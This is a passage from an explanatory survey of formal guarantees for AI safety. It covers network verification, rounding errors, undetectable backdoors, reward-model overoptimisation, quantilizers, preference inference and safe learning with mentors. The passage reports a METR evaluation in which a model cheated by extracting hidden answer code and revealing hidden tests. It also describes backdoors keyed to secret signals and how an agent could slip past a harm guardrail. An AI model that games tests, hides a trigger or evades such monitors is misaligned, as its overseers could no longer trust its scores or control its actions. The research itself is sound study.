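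Defenders of verification can reply that small distances are only one kind of requirement. The ACAS Xu proofs cover wide ranges of distance and speed. α,β-CROWN checked whether a drone's controller would bring it back to a stable state, and proved that it would for 68 of 80 regions and found violations in the other 12. In such problems a few numbers describe the whole situation, and engineers can state what should happen.

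For pictures, designers can train a second network to generate the images a camera might capture, then verify the two networks together. Kaulen and colleagues include a version in which the generator slants handwritten digits. Three tools settled all 72 questions, with 65 proofs and 7 violations. Such a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so φ now includes the claim that the generator imitates the real world well enough.

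### When rounding breaks a proof

Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds first, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors. Katz and colleagues regularly checked the accumulated error in their verifier, Reluplex, and corrected it when it exceeded one in a million, which is sensible but falls short of a strict proof.

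In 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a requirement on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice. Under the strict rule, a violation counted only if it appeared when they ran the network themselves. Under that rule, a tool called NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 networks, with 190 claimed proofs out of 200. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one in a million, 19 of those claims counted as wrong and NNV came last.

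Another set had 50 questions in which the designers had hidden a violation, so any reported proof was probably due to a bug. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12, and both received points for them under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations and had no answer marked wrong under either rule, though its team had designed this set.

Some of this can be fixed. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding in its own calculations. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the same idea, which would remove the need to trust a large and complicated verifier. People would still have to check that the proof describes the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

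### Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest trainer can give a network a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its answer when an input contains a secret signal. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

One of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions can add a backdoor to any classifier. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce, and hides the signature in tiny changes to the input. Anyone who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find an input where the backdoor changes the answer. For certain simpler training methods, they prove the stronger result that even someone who can read all the network's weights and training data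 cannot distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

A correct verifier still wouldn't approve a network with a backdoor. If the network has an adversarial example near every input, no valid proof of robustness exists, so the verifier will find a violation or run out of time. But if nobody can distinguish this network from one without a backdoor, a fast verifier must usually fail to certify that one too, because certifying it would distinguish the two. A buyer therefore can't expect to be able to certify whatever network an untrusted supplier provides.

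Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by training networks to be easy to verify and rejecting any that fail verification. Randomised smoothing also helps, because its theorem assumes nothing about f and so holds even if f has a backdoor. The guarantee covers any secret signal smaller than the certified radius, but not a larger one, such as a visible mark in the corner of a picture.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has also studied backdoors mathematically, partly because a backdoored model resembles an AI that behaves well during training and waits for a signal that it can safely misbehave.

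### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Existing methods treat a network as a list of numbers and don't use what it has learned. If researchers understood how a network gets its answers, they might be able to prove things about it with much less computation.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested ways to prove the accuracy of small one-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. The obvious way is to run the model on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, this takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs, and each extra number in the list multiplies the total by 64.

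Suppose we find that the model gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies whichever number gets the most attention. A proof can then group lists that have the same largest number and the same closest rival. For each group, we calculate the least attention that the largest number could get and check whether the model would still copy it. There are only 2,080 groups, because the rival can't be larger than the largest number. The result is a lower limit on accuracy, which may be below the true accuracy because the proof uses the worst case for every group.

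Gross and colleagues found evidence that better understanding shortens proofs. They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter limits, so a proof can be used to test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test and cites two follow-up papers.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". No explanation accounts for every number in a network, and a proof has to assume that everything left over combines in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 unexplained effects can each move the answer by 0.01, and the correct answer leads by 0.5. In the worst case, the effects add up to 1 and the proof fails. If the effects were randomly positive or negative, they would typically add up to about 0.1, and would overturn the answer only about once in 3.5 million cases. The gap between the worst and typical cases widens as networks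 get larger.

The models in this work were far smaller than any in commercial use. Gross and colleagues also failed to shorten much of the part of the proof about copying, and they say the proofs led to no really new insight into the models.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to give up the worst-case assumption. In the last example, it would report one in 3.5 million, assuming that the unexplained effects are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC's *Research update* calls this kind of method a heuristic estimator. The method estimates a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments are available, and new arguments can change the estimate.

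People don't need to understand those arguments. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a network could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. The goal is to do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation, for any quantity that sampling could estimate.

Estimating the probability of a failure without having to observe one would be most valuable when the failure is very rare. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. But suppose the model does this only when some internal score is more than six standard deviations above average. A few thousand inputs are enough to estimate the score's average and standard deviation. If the score follows a normal distribution, it will exceed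 that level on about one input in a billion, which gives us an estimate of how often the model will fail.

The estimate depends on the shape of the curve far beyond any observed value. If a backdoor sends the score to ten standard deviations on one input in a million, the estimate will be a thousand times too low, and testing a few thousand ordinary inputs will probably not reveal the error. ARC replies that a good estimator would also study the network's weights, which must contain the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues have shown that some backdoors cannot be found even by studying the weights.

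ARC has tested, on small language models, methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that use the model's internals beat simple random sampling. Importance sampling did best. It searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for having chosen them. ARC most wants a method that works without finding examples, which importance sampling still needs to do.

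The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned to simpler networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate the average output of a network with plain layers of neurons and random weights, without running the network. For wide networks, this estimate is more accurate than sampling. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to track how the estimate should change as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

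Even tiny trained networks are difficult to analyze. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters on which researchers can test methods for estimating a model's accuracy. They compare each estimate's error with the computation it took, because a crude estimate is easy to get. For example, one could guess without any analysis that a model choosing among ten numbers will be right 10% of the time.

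The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure and then training the model to reduce that estimate, if the method ever works for large trained models. Training would favour any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that leave the real danger unchanged.

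## Whether a learned objective stays reliable when a system maximises it

A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes, and developers train other systems to maximise its scores. Even if somebody proves that a reward model is accurate on average, a system that maximises its scores may choose the outcomes it scores too highly, like the planner that found the few plans a learned safety check got wrong.

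Suppose a reward model is right about every action except a few that make up one millionth of its data, and it overrates those by 1. Its average error is one in a million, which would be excellent for a predictor. But if the overrated actions have the highest scores, a system that always takes the highest-scoring action will take one of them every time and get 1 less reward than the model predicted. The system causes this distribution shift by acting differently from whoever produced the data, so it can happen even if the world stays the same.

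### How optimisation multiplies an error

Let ε be the average size of the reward model's error on its data, and suppose no available policy takes any action more than C times as often as it appears in those data. The model's average error on any policy's actions is then at most Cε. The model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the highest-scoring one by up to Cε each. So the regret, which is how much worse the chosen policy does than the best one, is at most 2Cε.

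Better data can restore the guarantee. If there are 1,000 possible actions, all equally common in the data, C can't exceed 1,000, so an average error of 5 in a million guarantees a regret of at most 0.01. With any finite number of actions, all of which appear in the data, a low enough error ensures low regret, but the rarer the rarest action is, the lower the error must be. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token answers, so trying to cover every answer can't give a useful guarantee for a language model.

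Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no clever method of choosing answers can avoid this problem completely. In their setting, a language model drafts answers to a prompt and an imperfect reward model scores them. Here ε is the root-mean-square error on the model's own drafts, and C is how many times likelier the ideal policy's answers are under that policy than under the language model, on average. For any method of choosing, there is a case in which the regret is at least

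¼ × ε × √C

If the language model writes an ideal answer about once in 1,600 attempts, C is about 1,600. With an error of 0.01, some cases then have a regret of at least 0.1, ten times the error.

The usual method, best-of-N, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that they include a good one, but also a badly overrated one. Suppose the reward model's only mistake is to score one answer too high by 1, and the language model writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.01. The overrated answer turns up about 1% of the time with N = 100, but 63% of the time with N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get steadily worse in this way as N grows. The best N depends on quantities that developers usually don't know, and may differ from one prompt to the next.

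### What happens when people measure it

Companies commonly train reward models on people's choices between two answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a six-billion-parameter reward model, because human labels are expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose and then fell.

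They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which the PAC-Bayes bounds also use. The true reward gained was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. By the formula for best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall but did not prevent it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

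More recent measurements use larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, let a reward model with 70 billion parameters play the people and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They also proved a ceiling on the gain, for the case where the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

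gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} )

K is the KL divergence the system may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data's part of the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a 37% gain from 500 times as much data. The useful divergence rises from 7.1 to 13.3, and optimising beyond that risks exploiting the reward model's errors with no prospect of more true reward.

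The experimental results were consistent with the slow growth. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish the two logarithmic formulas. Aouad and colleagues chose among answers from a fixed language model rather than training a new one. As in the 2022 study, the "true" reward was a score from another model, so neither study shows how far the scores would depart from what people want.

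Scores can also mislead when an ordinary program awards them. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

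| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The prompts and the wording of the tasks may also have affected how often the model cheated, so the result is not a general rate of cheating. But the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model on the same tasks, and anyone who trained a model on the raw scores would have rewarded the cheating. METR adds that it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them.

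### Taking a random action from the top 1%

If optimisation multiplies errors, one remedy is to limit the multiplication. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, needs a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the trades that human traders make:

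1. Rank the actions in the trusted distribution by their score.
2. Keep the top fraction q, measured by how often the actions occur.
3. Choose at random from those, in proportion to how often each occurs.

Discarding every action outside the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. So if a harm is never negative, its expected value is at most 1/q times its expected value under the trusted distribution. For example, if q is 0.01 and the expected harm under the trusted distribution is 0.0001, the new expected harm is at most 0.01. The proof makes no assumption about the score, so the bound holds even if the score is wrong about every action.

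The bound can't be lower without further assumptions. If one trade in 10,000 causes a crash, and all such trades are in the top 1%, the quantilizer will choose one of them 1% of the time. According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing gives the best guarantee when designers know only that the expected error is small on the trusted distribution. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should not forget mistakes they often make themselves.

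Best-of-100 has the same upper bound, because an action is at most 100 times as likely to appear in 100 draws as in one. This is why best-of-N is fairly safe for small N.

The factor multiplies with each decision. If a system quantilizes three decisions in a row with q = 0.01, some sequences of actions become a million times as likely, so the bound on the probability of a harm that needs all three steps may be useless. Designers can quantilize whole plans instead, which keeps the factor at 100. But if good plans are much rarer than one in a hundred, the system will usually choose a mediocre one.

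### Penalties and pessimism

Developers more often subtract a penalty from the reward when the system moves away from a trusted policy. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average, over the actions the system takes, of the logarithm of each action's probability under the system divided by its probability under the trusted policy. Because the divergence is an average, it can stay low even when a few actions become enormously more likely.

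For a harm that the trusted policy causes once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 satisfies all three limits in the table, but policies that satisfy only one of them can be much more dangerous.

| Quantity limited | Limit | Highest possible chance of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in the probability of any action | 100 times | 1% |
| Average increase, over the system's own actions | 100 times | 10% |
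| Average logarithm of the increase (KL divergence) | ln 100, or 4.6 | 57% |

A KL limit of 9.2 would allow the system to cause the harm every time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is close to zero. The result applies when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion actions. A system that seeks them out once in 100,000 actions raises its average score by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the trusted policy is below 0.0002. By seeking larger errors less often, it can keep the same gain while bringing the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Its true performance is no better than the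 trusted policy's, because the two behave almost identically. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to this complete failure to improve, though the rare actions could also do harm.

If errors have light tails, as in a normal distribution, a small divergence allows only a small increase in the score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes true performance arbitrarily high. Most of their evidence from two open reward models suggested light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the reward, with a divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the errors are probably not independent of quality, and later reward models may have heavier tails.

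A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed result but doesn't guarantee safety. The reward model at the start of this section never errs by more than 1, yet a strong optimiser still loses the full 1. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not measurably improve true reward at the same KL divergence.

Pessimism means acting on a low estimate of the reward where the evidence is weak. If one plan scores 0.7, give or take 0.05, and another scores 0.9, give or take 0.5, a pessimistic system compares 0.65 with 0.4 and chooses the first plan. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ, but this fails if they all score the same action too high.

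Huang and colleagues choose answers pessimistically by penalising the average increase in probability, the quantity in the middle row of the table. With a suitable penalty, the regret is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the best that any method can achieve. This limit holds however many answers are drawn. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate as N grew, while the pessimistic method kept nearly all of its gains. Its guarantee still depends on ε and C, and developers can estimate ε only by comparing the reward model with the true reward, which they may not be able to observe.

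### Whether behaviour reveals what people want

All the results so far assume that a true reward exists and that somebody can measure errors against it. If the true reward is what people want, a system has to infer it from what they do and say. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine the true reward.

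They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any other reward function R′, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given. That planner and R′ together fit the observations perfectly, so the observations cannot rule out any reward function.

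A man who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Watching more games won't settle this, because both explanations predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to conclude that, whatever an agent does for him, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some possible reward function.

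Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules, or wants only to do exactly what they do. Simplicity also can't separate the sensible explanation from its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite of what we think and is consistently very bad at getting it, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few instructions to the program.

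Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is longer than the shortest absurd ones, because it must specify which actions are mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, can change how much they will pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to count this as a bias but paying more for better chocolate as a preference.

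Critics have concentrated on the conjecture, replying that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A "law" that lists every event also fits all the observations, yet few people doubt that simplicity helps physicists find real laws. Critics add that if brains work by pursuing goals, the sensible explanation may be long and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour. The shortest absurd explanations start from the behaviour, so in that case they could not be shorter than the sensible one.

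This reply weakens the claim about length, but it doesn't remove the reversed explanation. If the reversal takes ten extra bits, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for each bit makes the reversed explanation about a thousand times less likely than the original. Further observation wouldn't increase that factor, and a different programming language could change it. The comparison with physics is also imperfect. Predicting a person's behaviour doesn't require separating their wants from their mistakes, but a system meant to help must serve the wants without copying the mistakes. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes interpreting people to predict them from interpreting them to satisfy their preferences.

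Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People judge one another's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Designers can give a system such assumptions, and current reward models already contain one. They usually assume that a person prefers answer i to answer j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β))

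where β measures how noisy people's choices are. If β is 1 and one answer is better by 1, people choose it 73% of the time. This rules out the reversed explanation, since it makes the better answer the more likely choice. But it treats mistakes as random noise. If people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn that confidence is what they want, and more comparisons will only make it surer.

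### What guaranteed value learning would require

A guarantee needs an assumption about how people's choices reflect what they want, evidence that the reward model is accurate on some trusted distribution, and a proved limit on how far the system can depart from that distribution. Only the limit is purely mathematical. Observing people's behaviour cannot by itself establish the assumption about their choices.

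Even if the assumption is right, a guarantee can require a lot of evidence. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is allowed to lose at most 0.01 per decision through errors in the reward model. The average error on the trusted distribution must then be at most 0.0001. If every error has size 1, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 checked examples with no mistakes. Keeping the total loss over a thousand decisions to 0.01 takes about 30 million such examples, and the decisions must arise under the same conditions as the examples. A company might collect that much evidence for a narrow task with quick feedback, such as sorting support requests, but not for decisions whose effects take years to appear.

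Limiting how far a system can depart from a trusted distribution also limits what it can achieve. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark hoped that a learned concept such as injury could constrain a capable planner in radically new contexts. A quantilizer can't choose a plan that its trusted distribution gives zero probability. If that distribution contains only things that people have already done, the system will never try a new medical treatment, however good.

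## Whether an agent can learn without risking an irreversible mistake

Unlike a quantilizer, most learning agents have to try new things, and some of their mistakes can't be undone. Theorists have proved that an agent can learn while causing catastrophes hardly more often than a mentor would, if it can ask the mentor for help and can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. But in complicated environments, these guarantees require the agent to ask so many questions, or do so much computation, that nobody can yet rely on them in practice.

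### Why a regret bound permits disaster

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its total regret over T steps. A typical guarantee is that regret grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per step approaches zero. Over 10,000 steps, √T is 100, which allows 100 mistakes that each add 1 to the regret. That is acceptable for a program that recommends films, but not for a surgical robot. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour and see what works.

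The proofs allow this because they assume that no mistake is permanent. Some compare the agent with the best policy on the same sequence of situations, as if its actions had no effect on what came next. Others assume that the agent can always return to where it was, or that somebody resets it after each attempt. Another approach measures only how well the agent does from its current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, note that an agent that has caused an irreversible catastrophe scores perfectly on this measure, since none of its later actions make any difference.

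In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if entering it causes a loss the agent can never make up. Algorithms designed to have low regret in a wide enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they come across, because they keep trying actions at random.

A regret bound can still permit catastrophes even when each one is assigned a very large loss. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* explains that regret in standard models often grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome has a loss of a million instead of 1, a regret bound of 100 becomes 100 million, which still allows 100 catastrophes.

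### Two unmarked doors

Suppose an agent is in a room with two identical doors. Behind one, it will earn a reward of 1 every day forever, and behind the other, it will earn nothing forever. If it opens the left door first with probability p, its chance of ruin is p if the left door is the bad one and 1 − p if the right door is. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. The agent can also refuse to open either door, but then it earns nothing.

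A more intelligent agent would do no better, because nothing it can observe in the room depends on which door is which. Kosoy and Plaut both use versions of this example to show that no algorithm can guarantee low regret when traps are possible and the agent can learn only from its own experience. Such a guarantee requires someone to give the agent information it can't safely collect itself.

### Saying "I don't know"

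*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a framework in which a learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times.

Suppose a learner starts with a list of N rules, one of which is always right. It makes a prediction only if all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer, and deletes every rule that was wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so this happens at most N − 1 times. With 1,000 rules, the learner may output "I don't know" 999 times, but it never makes a mistake. A learner that always followed the majority of the remaining rules would make at most nine mistakes, because each one would remove at least half the list. That is much more efficient if mistakes do little harm, but it doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal.

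The two-door case has only two candidate rules, so the agent needs to say "I don't know" only once, as long as someone answers. If it opens a door to find out instead, it faces the same risk as before. The correct rule must also be on the list of candidates; otherwise, all the remaining rules may give the same wrong answer.

### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an adviser, who then acts on its behalf. The theorem assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and chooses the best action with at least some small probability. The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the adviser's behavior.

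The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might do the same under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action does not lead into a trap, because the adviser never enters one. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser. The agent can outperform its adviser because it can always choose the best of the actions that the adviser takes only occasionally.

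When the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on its total regret grows eightfold, so the bound on its average regret halves, while the number of delegations roughly doubles. But the bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses, and the theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, whereas a real agent rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice.

### Why questions and catastrophes can both become rare

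Plaut, Zhu and Russell allow infinitely many situations. At each step, their agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action a has some probability μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying these probabilities over all T steps gives the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes μ, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

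Knowledge must also transfer between similar situations, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

With L = 1, copying what the mentor did in a situation 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. For example, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same response as a 3.1-millimetre spot. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the distance has to be defined so that those two spots are far apart.

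Local generalisation alone is not enough. Suppose each situation is a random point on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the mentor's choice between two actions in one section gives no information about the choice in the next. With L = 1, the wrong action can add an average of 1 in 40,000 to the risk at each step. An agent that takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as T grows if the share of steps with a question falls to zero.

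Their main theorem therefore adds that the mentor's policy comes from a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. A finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension is enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random according to the weights.
2. At some randomly chosen steps it asks the mentor anyway, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
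3. At the other steps, it looks for the most similar situation in which, after asking for help, it saw the mentor take the action that the chosen policy recommends.
4. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

The random checks keep the number of wrong actions low, and the distance test limits the danger of each one. When a single number describes each situation, the number of wrong actions over T steps grows roughly as T^(1/3), while the added risk from each shrinks as T^(−2/3), so the total added risk shrinks as T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would produce about 100 wrong actions, each adding a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1%.

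The agent asks questions less often over time because it eventually runs out of unfamiliar situations. How long this takes depends heavily on the number of dimensions. A line of length 1 has room for about 10,000 points that are all at least 1/10,000 apart, while a ten-dimensional box with sides of length 1 has room for about 10⁴⁰. The table shows what the theorem's rates imply, again without constants and logarithms.

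| Numbers describing a situation | Steps | Share of steps with a question | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 million | 72% | 52% |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 10% | 1% |

The added risk is the total for the whole run. It is lower for longer runs because the agent sets a stricter distance test from the start, not because the risk falls during a run.

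An agent that does nothing may avoid catastrophe, so avoiding it is only part of the aim. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues proves that an agent with a mentor can both avoid catastrophe and earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. An agent can earn less than the mentor by reaching worse situations or by acting worse in the situations it reaches. The paper shows that an algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe limits both losses. It describes its result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment where mistakes may be permanent.

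### Acting only if the worst plausible model approves

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent starts with a very large set of possible models of the world and updates its belief in each as it gathers evidence. Before acting, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β. It scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that plan, then chooses the plan with the highest score. It asks a mentor for help when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan looks worthless in the worst case.

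Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event from a broad class. The designers don't have to list the events or know how to describe them. Suppose nobody has ever released a certain toxin. The agent's set of models contains the true model of the world and a copy that is identical except that all rewards stop forever once somebody releases the toxin. As long as nobody does, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can rule out the copy. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the copy into account, and under that model any plan to release the toxin earns no reward after the release.

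The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial belief in the copy. If w is 1 in 100,000, keeping this bound to 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. An event that takes longer to describe usually has a smaller w, so protecting against it requires a more pessimistic agent.

The proof also applies to good events. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, the agent also considers a model in which curing it ends all reward. The mentor therefore has to do many new things first. But the agent can do more than imitate the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two familiar actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to prefer the one that gives more reward. They also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero, but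 they don't say how quickly.

### Asking the most worried theory

An agent built by someone else may not be pessimistic, but a separate system could still block its dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm. The guardrail in Bengio's later Scientist AI plan needs the same kind of estimate.

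They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If the members average their predictions, a majority that sees no danger can outvote the one who is right. If they always act on the highest prediction of harm, they will never underestimate the danger, but one very implausible theory could block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore take plausibility into account as well. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, they multiply each theory's probability by the chance of harm that it predicts, and choose the theory with the largest product:

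| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 8% | 50% | 0.040 |
| C | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

The average prediction in this invented example is 6.7%, but the cautious limit is 50%, which comes from theory B. This is a valid upper limit if A or B is true, but not if C is. By the theorem, the limit becomes valid once there is enough evidence, because the true theory is then the most probable. Another theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether the limit is valid yet.

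Bengio and colleagues also consider observations that depend on one another, as an agent's usually do. Their limits for this case hold only with a chosen probability, and demanding more certainty generally makes them looser. An inequality from Cohen and Hutter's proof shows how such a limit can work. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in twenty. If it starts at 1%, then with 95% confidence it never falls below 0.05%, so the highest prediction of harm among all theories above 0.05% is a valid limit. For 99.9% confidence, the cut-off falls to 0.001%, and as many as 100,000 theories could qualify.

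All these limits assume that the true theory is among those considered and that the system can calculate the theories' probabilities accurately. The system also needs data about harm. If that data comes from a record in the world, an agent might get past the guardrail by seeking out situations where harm happens but isn't recorded.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

An agent can also learn to avoid irreversible mistakes by training on artificial situations, where its failures do no harm. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed this approach in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). A red team invents situations in which the agent might do something catastrophic, a judge reviews what the agent does in them, and the agent trains on any failures. The process then repeats.

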